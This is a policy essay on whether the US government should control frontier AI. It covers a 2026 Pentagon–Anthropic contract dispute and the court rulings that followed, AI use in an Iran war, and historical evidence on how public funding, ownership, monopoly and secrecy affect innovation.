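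Aschenbrenner also claims that regulation is too slow for the crisis he expects. Washington can act quickly when it uses powers it already has, as the June shutdown showed. Building defences takes longer. Harris and Harris estimate that essential infrastructure takes years, and warn that nobody can add proper security to a finished data centre. But a national project would face the same problem as private companies, since both need vetted staff, trusted components and protected buildings. Starting early matters more here than who owns the infrastructure, and the Harrises, who take the idea of a national project seriously, list steps the government could take immediately without one.

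Regulation would struggle most if a company had just built something close to superintelligence, could not protect it from China and refused to stop. Inspectors could report the danger and an emergency order could halt the work, but someone would still have to guard the weights and decide what to do with them. The government might need to take custody of the system within days. It could prepare by writing the legal authority, getting security clearances for staff and securing a site in advance, while the companies continue to compete.

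## Who decides how the armed forces may use AI

The American armed forces already fight with AI that private companies build, so supporters of state control have an argument that does not depend on forecasts of superintelligence. If a supplier can forbid certain uses of its model, change it or switch it off, the military lacks assured access, meaning commanders cannot count on having the tool when they need it. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought this claim before two courts.

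### The contract and its two limits

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes this history, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

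Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its ordinary customers. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It could not see what the military typed into Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

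In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

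The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If he was right, the two sides mostly agreed about what the military should do but disagreed about who could set the limits. A contract would have kept those limits in place even if officials changed their minds or the law changed, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to do anything the law allowed.

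### A blacklist and two rulings

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February, though he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

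The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, told Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft that "we are very close here".

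The Pentagon relied on two different laws, which helps explain why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other. A 2010 procurement law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under that law. She ruled that an open disagreement over contract terms was not sabotage. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. A week later Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

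His claim had some basis, because the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war.

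On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good motives, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at deceit and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

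On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands in the meantime. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) agrees with the company's reading of the law and criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threat. The full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse wrote on 20 November that it would probably take up this case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

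### Whether a supplier can take its model away

The government's case for treating Anthropic as a risk has four steps:

1. The armed forces rely on AI in their operations.
2. A supplier that can forbid a use, or change how a model behaves, can deny them that AI at a critical moment.
3. The Pentagon cannot be sure of detecting a hidden change, because nobody fully understands how these models work inside.
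4. A supplier that insists on its own limits is therefore a security risk, whatever its motives.

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter it "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". But Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after handing it over. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud providers have tested it. By the time Judge Lin ruled, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access deployed systems.

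New versions are a more serious concern, because Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour in training. The military could keep the version it has, but it would soon be out of date, and the D.C. majority observed that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that its testing would miss a planted fault. This is a good answer to an accusation against one company, but it is less reassuring to a commander, because testers can only try the situations they think of.

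But this concern applies to every supplier. OpenAI and Google also train their own new versions, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If step 3 is right, replacing Claude with a competitor's model only changes which company the military has to trust. Dropping one company makes sense only if it has a problem the others don't. Otherwise, the consistent response would be for the government to build its own models, or at least to put its own engineers inside every supplier.

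Michael thought there was. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the D.C. court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might one day make its software stop working. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had ever tried to interfere with an operation.

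Michael's better example came from the negotiations of 4 December 2025, when, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them at the moment it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone, so a contract that required such a call would be flawed. The two sides could have fixed this by agreeing on the exceptions in advance.

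Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits the assured-access argument better than the blacklist does, because compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would have kept it available, while banning it left the military with one model fewer. Lin considered the threat inconsistent with the designation, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security instead of a danger to it. The two ideas are not quite contradictory, since a military can depend on a supplier it does not trust. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so it remains unclear whether the Act can force a company to drop its terms of use.

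### AI in the war with Iran

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. If so, the military went to war using a model whose maker it had just blacklisted, and the model kept working. This is the closest thing to a practical test of whether a supplier in open dispute with the government would cut off the military's access, though it is only one case and Anthropic had agreed to a phase-out.

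One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Both he and the military say that a human makes the final decision.

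Government ownership of Claude or Maven would probably not have prevented the strike if the reported causes are correct. Out-of-date intelligence can cause errors in a state-owned model as easily as in a private one, and officers can ignore warnings whoever owns the software. Anthropic's two limits would not have helped either, since neither applies to a human-approved strike on a foreign target.

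Ownership might make more difference to the investigation. A government that both built and used the model could compare its own test results with combat records, which Anthropic cannot see. But a contract could also require the company and the military to share that information. And a supplier outside the chain of command has some value because it can say its product is not ready for a task, as Anthropic did about lethal autonomous warfare.

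The government also uses privately built AI for cyber defence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began deploying it, and the White House budget office started writing rules so that other agencies could use it too. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, so part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat was reportedly using its newest model within weeks.

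Anthropic had good reason to appear cooperative while it was suing the government, but it could have withheld Mythos from the agencies that were shunning the company. Instead, it offered national security customers free help with securing critical software. Officials got access to Mythos without the guarantee that state ownership would have provided.

### Whether the punishment drove suppliers away

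Anthropic's supporters point out that the military needs willing sellers, because private companies build the best models and have other customers. If a company that refuses a contract term can lose those customers as well as the contract, working for the military becomes riskier than never starting. Some companies will then stay away, others will keep quiet about their models' weaknesses, and the armed forces will get worse AI. Anthropic does not claim a right to the Pentagon's business. At a hearing in May, its lawyer said the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

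The D.C. majority thought that might not be enough, because contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the military. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That reasoning supports extending a ban to subcontractors, but not stopping a boot maker from using accounting software that runs on Claude.

The measures hurt Anthropic at first. More than a hundred business customers told it they had doubts about working with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government responded that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because she had temporarily blocked the measures by then. After the block, the administration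 allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

Trade associations for other suppliers told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although it had just lost business to their employers. In October, former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, asked for a rehearing. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. These filings are evidence of what people fear, and some of those people have an interest in limiting the government's power over contractors.

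So far, however, other AI companies have been willing to work with the Pentagon despite its break with Anthropic. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In May, about two months after it blacklisted Anthropic, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight AI companies. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, based on contract records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government.

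The evidence here includes no clear case of a supplier leaving military work because of what happened to Anthropic. Its competitors may instead have learned that it is safer to sign than to argue. Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The damage that Anthropic's supporters predict would also be slow and hard to see. There is no record when a start-up decides never to bid for a defence contract, or when an engineer doubts a model's reliability and says nothing. For now, the military loses little by switching away from Anthropic as long as OpenAI and Google keep up with it. It loses more when one company is ahead in something important, and the government's rush to use Mythos in April suggests that officials thought Anthropic was ahead.

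### Securing access without ownership

The military could lose access to a model in several ways, and remedies short of ownership deal with different ones:

| Remedy | If a company forbids a use | If a company cuts off a model in service | If a company withholds or alters the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Works if the company agrees | Works if the military holds a copy | Helps, by requiring notice and testing |
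| Several suppliers | Works unless they all refuse | Works after a delay | Works if another company's model is as good |
| Government-held copy | Works only with the legal right to use it freely | Works | Does not help |
| Government-built model | Works | Works | Works, but the model may be weaker |

Contract terms are the least burdensome remedy. They could guarantee that the military can keep using a model for a fixed period after any dispute, and specify what happens in an emergency. The six-month phase-out of Claude did roughly this, although Trump imposed it with a threat of criminal consequences. Contract terms also require the company's agreement.

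If the military has several suppliers, it can turn to another when one refuses. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other vendors to choose from. The 2026 dispute shows roughly how long switching takes. In early March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 10 September, about a week after that period ended, its technology chief said that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

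Half a year is manageable when the old model keeps running, but it would have been dangerous if Claude had stopped in the first week of the war. To guard against that, the Pentagon would need to install and test a second model for each important task in advance, and pay for both.

The Pentagon already has something close to a government-held copy of Claude, because the model runs on systems that Anthropic cannot access. A legal right to keep and use the model weights would also protect the military if a supplier went bankrupt or left the defence business. But the copy would become outdated, and each additional place that stores the weights gives spies another target.

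A copy also keeps the behavior the company trained into it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. Without the company's help or engineers who could retrain the model, the government might own a copy that would not do what officials wanted and have no one to fix it.

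Sitaraman and Pascal propose a government-built model, the only one of these remedies that would end dependence on AI companies altogether. Since it would probably lag behind the most advanced models, it makes most sense as a backup for tasks that must continue whatever happens to a supplier, especially those a somewhat older model can do well enough.

Owning a frontier company would also let the government decide how engineers train the next version, and the company could no longer refuse a use. The government can already buy much of that control over training, as it did with Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national security users. Ending the company's ability to refuse would matter most if every leading company refused a use that the country needed. In 2026, one company refused and its competitors took the work. If they all refused because their models were too unreliable, buying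 the companies would not make the models safer to use.

Congress could also have settled this dispute without changing who owns or builds AI. If a statute had clearly prohibited AI mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human decision, "all lawful uses" would have excluded both, and Anthropic could probably have signed. If Congress had instead chosen to allow them, the Pentagon would have had a much stronger argument that a company should not overrule that choice.

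## Whether government direction slows innovation

Opponents of state control expect it to make American models fall behind, which would make secure access to them worth little. They attribute the American lead to competition between companies and think government officials would slow progress.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest version of this argument in June 2026. He describes markets as a "discovery process" in which a country finds out which ideas work by letting many firms try them, because nobody knows beforehand. A government that co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses to allow. Thierer opposes small stakes as well as full ownership, but he would accept broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

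In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worry more about the conflict of interest when a regulator is also a shareholder. Officials who buy AI might also favour a company the government partly owns over a newer competitor. NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* mainly argues that companies can change strategy overnight and Washington can't, so copying China's methods would throw away the American advantage: "We cannot out-nationalize a totalitarian state." NetChoice is a trade association for large technology companies, which would lose power under state control.

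The economist Tyler Cowen made a more qualified case in March, in a Free Press column called "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". He warned that the government might be tempted to slow AI when its enemies would not. But he also sees a role for the state. In a passage he reposted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race*, he recommends private development together with a prudent, expert approach to military procurement. He thinks the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, not from the companies.

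Together, these writers rely on four premises:

1. Competing companies find out which ideas work faster than officials could by planning.
2. Officials with power over AI companies would use it partly for political ends.
3. Companies that the government owns or protects stagnate, and newcomers cannot replace them.
4. If American companies slow down, rivals such as China will overtake them.

All four premises are empirical, though the last is a forecast that depends on how much the Americans slow down and how fast China moves. Rejecting state control also requires the value judgement that the lost speed matters more than any security gained. Someone could believe all four premises and still accept a month's delay to a model that can break into banks.

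Huddleston and DeHaven support the first premise with old headlines. In 1998 Fortune reported that Yahoo had won the search wars, and in 2007 the Guardian asked whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly. They ask what would have happened if the government had chosen these companies as national champions. But private investors made the same mistake. News Corp bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold the site six years later for about $35 million. The example shows that one investor's mistake does little harm when Google and Facebook can raise money from somebody else, but it doesn't show that investors choose better than officials.

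AI's history is better evidence. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI, then a nonprofit with far fewer resources than Google, chose to train ever larger transformers to predict text. A government planner in 2018 would have had little reason to favor this approach over the work of Google's DeepMind, which was famous for AI that mastered games.

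### Four kinds of government involvement

Both sides cite history, but their examples often involve different kinds of government action:

- **Public funding:** the government pays for research that companies or universities carry out.
- **Public ownership:** the government holds shares in the company that does the work.
- **Monopoly:** one organisation does the work without competitors, whether it is public or private.
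- **Secrecy:** the government restricts who may learn about, use or sell the results.

A government can pay a private company without owning it, own one of several competitors without creating a monopoly, or order a firm it neither owns nor pays to keep its work secret. A national AI project would probably combine at least funding, monopoly and secrecy, so evidence about funding alone cannot show that the project would succeed.

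### Public funding

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that when government-funded research rose by 10%, companies increased their own research by 5% to 6%. They studied 26 industries across the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years, and a separate set of French firms. Critics of public research spending worry about the opposite effect, called crowding out. If a country has a fixed number of engineers and the government hires more of them, companies have fewer.

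It is hard to measure how government funding affects private research, because governments may fund industries that are already growing. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence budgets. American military research spending rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for reasons unrelated to any industry's prospects, and aerospace received much more of the increase than textiles. They estimate that private research spending in the United States was $85 billion higher than it would have been without government-funded defence research.

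Some of their findings are less encouraging for a government that wants a lead over other countries. Foreign companies in the same industry also did more research. American spending on chemicals, for example, raised private research in Germany. The effect on productivity was small. A one-third increase in military research between 2001 and 2004 added about 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

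Public money attracts private money partly because it covers fixed costs such as laboratories and helps firms that cannot borrow. Frontier AI companies can raise a lot of money but compete for scarce researchers and chips, so subsidising them is more likely to crowd out private investment. The study is therefore stronger evidence for funding universities and small firms than for subsidising OpenAI.

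During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a federal agency, paid universities and companies to work on military problems. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced the inventions it funded and found that the money started technology clusters, places where many firms and inventors work on related things, across the United States. High-tech start-ups and jobs grew in the same places, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Officials chose many of the problems, but the universities and companies did the research and kept operating after the war.

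The Air Force's small-business research programme had always requested specific products, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared applicants that narrowly won an award with applicants that narrowly lost, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Its main sample was 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

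| Outcome for the firm | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a military contract outside the programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No gain |
| Raises venture capital | 12 points more likely | No gain |
| Obtains a patent | 8.9 points more likely | No gain |
| Wins another award from the same programme | No effect | More likely |

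Open competitions attracted younger firms, but this does not explain the whole difference. Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* reports that a large gap remained among 507 firms that applied to both open and specified competitions. Specified competitions also led to more patents when their wording was looser. The defence company Anduril got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

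Howell and colleagues provide good evidence for part of the first premise, because officials who specified a product missed technology they did not know existed. But officials themselves fixed the problem by asking a broader question, and the awards were small and unclassified. Howell and colleagues suggest that open competitions work best for technology that comes in separable parts and has civilian buyers. Many AI applications fit that description, but training a frontier model fits it less well because it takes one huge integrated effort.

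### Public ownership

In *Innovation at State-Owned Enterprises*, Bortolotti, Fotak and Wolfe (2019) studied 4,246 listed firms in Europe between 2000 and 2009, of which 1,297 had some government ownership at some point. Those 1,297 firms spent an average of $51.9 million a year on research, against $16.45 million at private firms, but they were also larger and more profitable. After adjusting for such differences, Bortolotti and colleagues found that having a government shareholder raised research spending by about 40%.

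Only minority state stakes increased research spending. Firms with majority state ownership spent no more on research than private ones, and they cut that spending in the years before national elections. Bortolotti and colleagues think politicians moved the money to things voters would notice sooner, such as jobs.

Governments might buy into firms that already do more research. To check this, Bortolotti and colleagues looked at stakes that governments held only through other institutions, many of them acquired in bank rescues. When Britain took over the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008, for instance, it became the indirect owner of 1.09% of a coffee-shop chain. The main results held for these stakes.

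State-owned firms spent $3.22 million on research per patent, compared with $2.37 million for private firms. Investors placed little commercial value on the state-owned firms' patents, although other inventors cited those of majority state-owned firms more often. This may mean that state-owned firms do more research that benefits everyone but is hard to sell. A government that wanted more AI safety research might consider that an advantage.

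The extra research spending came from firms that had been short of money, and state ownership made it easier for them to borrow. A 5% federal stake in OpenAI would probably not have the same effect, because OpenAI can already raise money privately.

Broader comparisons are less favourable to state ownership. The International Monetary Fund compared about a million firms in 109 countries and found that state-owned ones were a third less productive on average. Its presentation of this research, *State-Owned Enterprises*, measures productivity as sales per employee. By that measure, a state railway that keeps fares low and rural stations open will look unproductive even if it is well run. The World Bank's *New Report Reveals Large Presence of State-Owned Businesses in Competitive Sectors* (2023) links a larger state presence in developing countries to fewer new firms and more concentrated markets.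 It attributes this to favourable regulation and soft budget constraints, meaning that managers expect a rescue if their firms lose money. These findings support the third premise as a general tendency, but few of the firms resemble a frontier AI company.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from individual companies. The IMF points out that Lower Saxony, a German state, has only 20% of the votes in Volkswagen but can veto factory closures. In an American case Thierer cites, the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. An AI company with the same kind of shareholder might have to keep a data centre open in a politically important state even after finding a cheaper site.

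### Monopoly

The evidence on monopoly is the thinnest of the four. According to Microeconomic Insights, America's main defence contractors produced about 15% more innovations than similar firms outside defence in 1976, measured by patents weighted by how often later patents cited them. By 2019 they produced about 15% fewer, or 40% fewer excluding the contractors' citations of each other. Over the same period, mergers left a few very large contractors, and their profits rose.

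If the government merged the frontier AI companies and became their main customer, it would create a similar market. But the contractors' decline is only correlated with that kind of market. Software start-ups were taking over much of the frontier at the time, and most of them had no interest in defence. Narrow military specifications may also have done damage, as the Air Force results suggest.

Some monopolies have also been inventive. Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947, when AT&T had a regulated monopoly over most of the American telephone system and could afford research that took decades to pay off. Other companies, such as Texas Instruments and Sony, then did much of the work of turning the transistor into products. They could do so because AT&T licensed the invention, and a 1956 antitrust settlement forced it to share its existing patents.

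Critics on the left distrust monopoly too. Glickman, Kak and Myers West, a historian and the two directors of the AI Now Institute, criticise government support for the private AI giants, arguing that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. If they are right, avoiding state control is not enough to protect competition, because a few private companies could dominate the market with public help.

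### Secrecy

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing it might harm national defence. The inventor could not get a patent while the order was in force and had no right of appeal. The office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. At the height of the war, it issued orders on more than half of all applications in fields such as radar and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

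Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found 8,475 of the sealed applications in archives and tracked what happened to the firms. Firms with a larger share of their applications in a field sealed were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts suffered most. Sealed inventions also stayed off the market for a time. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms from secret patents and found almost none in 1944 and 1946, but they were no longer scarce by 1949.

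Because the orders ended together, an invention sealed in 1940 stayed secret for years and one sealed in 1945 for only months. Among firms without research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite inventions sealed in 1945 than those sealed in 1940. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded. So longer secrecy prevented some of the work that would have followed in the first few years, but the ideas were not permanently forgotten.

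The secrecy orders did keep information from spreading. In a summary of the research, Gross reports that new words from the sealed patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became much more common in books as soon as the orders ended. The study's main weakness is that a firm may have stopped patenting without doing less research. Gross thinks research did fall, because the large firms, which could have switched to trade secrets most easily, reduced their patenting the least.

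The frontier AI companies already hide most of their methods, so government secrecy would probably do less damage to them than it did to those small firms. OpenAI could build on the transformer in 2018 because Google had published it, and Google would be much less likely to publish such a discovery today. The wartime research contractors showed no measurable loss of later citations, perhaps because they could get permission to share inventions with each other. Secrecy rules for AI would therefore do less harm if cleared researchers at different companies could exchange results, though the rules would still hurt start-ups and universities outside the system.

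### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Supporters of a national project usually point to the Manhattan Project. It began in 1942, cost about $2 billion and tested an atomic bomb within three years, although nobody knew at the start how to make enough of the explosive material. The project had a clear goal and a single customer, the government, which hardly cared about the price.

The first premise does not explain this success very well, unless the project counts as a kind of competition. Since its leaders could not tell which production method would work, they paid for three ways of enriching uranium at once, as well as reactors to make plutonium. In 1944 their first design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable, and the Los Alamos laboratory reorganised to develop another. Private companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran many of the plants. A government can evidently try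 many ideas at once if it is willing to pay for those that fail.

Whether frontier AI resembles the atomic bomb depends on what the government wants from it. A project to build one superintelligent system before China, as Aschenbrenner imagines, would have a single customer and a fairly clear goal, though success would be harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. AI for the whole economy has millions of customers, who keep finding uses that its developers did not expect. Those developers have to sell their product and release a better version every few months, which the Manhattan Project never had to do.

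Apollo is an even weaker model for a commercial industry. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and NASA achieved it in 1969 for about $25 billion, most of which went to private contractors. The engineering was extremely hard, but the basic physics was known and the goal stayed the same for eight years. Moon landings had no other customers, and the last crew returned in 1972. Four decades later, SpaceX began landing and reusing its rockets, which made launches much cheaper. NASA had helped by paying for a cargo service to the space station and leaving the rocket's design to the company.

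### Airlines and Japanese computers

Thierer's favourite precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. The board and its predecessor admitted no new major national airlines between 1938 and 1978. Alfred Kahn, an economist who later ran the board, wrote in 1971 that regulators come to identify the public interest with the existing companies they rely on. He concluded that the board was beyond repair and helped Congress abolish it.

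This is strong evidence that regulators can keep newcomers out, but weaker evidence that regulation makes technology stagnate, because American aircraft improved greatly in those years. Airlines that could not compete on price competed with faster planes, and jets replaced propeller planes on the main routes. Military buying also helped, since Boeing developed its first jet airliner alongside a tanker for the Air Force.

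The board also did a different job from the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks that aircraft are safe and continued to do so after 1978. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities resembles those safety checks, while deciding which AI companies may compete resembles the board's work. But a year-long certification process that would be tolerable for an airliner, which stays in production for decades, would be useless for a frontier model that may be out of date in months.

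Japan's Fifth Generation project is the precedent closest in subject matter. In 1982 the country's trade ministry started a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason with logical rules, handle many steps at once and eventually understand ordinary language. It spent roughly $400 million. The engineers built working machines, but hardly anyone bought them, because ordinary processors had become faster and cheaper. AI researchers also moved away from logical rules towards systems that learn from data.

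The task resembled frontier AI in the respect most relevant to the first premise, because officials had to choose a technical approach while experts still disagreed about what would work. They chose one that lost out to others. The same ministry had done much better with memory chips in the late 1970s, when Japanese companies were catching up with American ones and knew what they had to build.

But the Fifth Generation project is weak evidence about ownership or monopoly. Fujitsu, NEC and the other companies involved stayed private and went on selling ordinary computers, so the failure did Japan little harm. Private investors also backed the wrong machines, and American start-ups that sold specialised computers for AI collapsed in the late 1980s. The project would have been a disaster only if Japan had made all its computer companies follow the same plan.

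### Who built the technology behind AI

Supporters of state control reply that the American technology industry exists because of the government. Moretti and colleagues list the technologies that admirers of military research usually cite, including computers, semiconductors, GPS and the internet. The Navy also paid for the perceptron, a 1950s ancestor of the neural networks used in today's AI. Thierer and NetChoice credit the internet's success to innovation without permission. That fairly describes the companies that grew up on the internet in the 1990s, but the Pentagon had paid for the original network.

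Opponents of state control can answer that the government did most of this by funding and buying. Two private companies, Texas Instruments and Fairchild, invented the integrated circuit. Missile programmes and Apollo then bought most of the early supply, at prices few other customers would pay, and the manufacturers learned to make the chips cheaply. The government did not own Fairchild or decide what else it could sell. A private contractor also built the switching computers for the Pentagon's network.

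The counter-reply is mostly right, with some exceptions. The government owns and runs the GPS satellites, and it owned the bomb laboratories. Besides providing money, Pentagon research managers chose the problems and often the people. But they rarely stopped a company from pursuing a different idea with its own money. That is the important difference between the history supporters cite and a project that would absorb OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

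### What this means for each degree of control

The fourth premise depends on whether control delays products or slows research. Suppose the American lead is seven months and both countries are advancing at the same speed. A rule that delays every release by twelve days makes customers wait, but the lead stays close to seven months if the laboratories keep working. A rule that slows American research by 10% would erase the lead in about six years, and one that halves its speed would erase it in 14 months.

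Reporting and testing requirements leave research decisions with the company, and none of the evidence here suggests that they would slow innovation much. They could burden small developers, so it makes sense to limit them to the most capable models.

Conditions on release are more of a risk, though a short review causes far less delay than wartime secrecy did. Sealed applications from 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer than others to become patents, while the limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days. The Civil Aeronautics Board is a better warning, because a review with no deadline or clear test could become a way to decide which companies may compete. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring officials to approve, within a fixed time, any model that passes a published safety test.

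Priority orders take capacity away from other work. Gross found that American patent applications fell by nearly half by 1943, as the country moved resources from invention to war production. The country accepted that loss to win the war. A standing government claim on scarce chips could also reduce invention in peacetime, though by less, and there would be less reason to accept the loss.

A minority stake without votes would probably do little to help or harm innovation. The studies of European firms give no reason to fear a small government shareholding in itself, but they also suggest that rich companies would gain little from one. U.S. Steel and Volkswagen show that a government's veto over closures or other business decisions is more dangerous than the size of its stake. If the federal government wants a share of the profits, it can take one without such powers.

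A government-led project would do best with one well-defined task, several teams trying different methods, and an end date. The government could run such a project for a military system while the commercial industry carries on. Merging the leading companies would be much riskier. American AI would depend on a single organisation's guesses about a technology that has surprised most experts, and no outside company would be close enough to the frontier to prove those guesses wrong.

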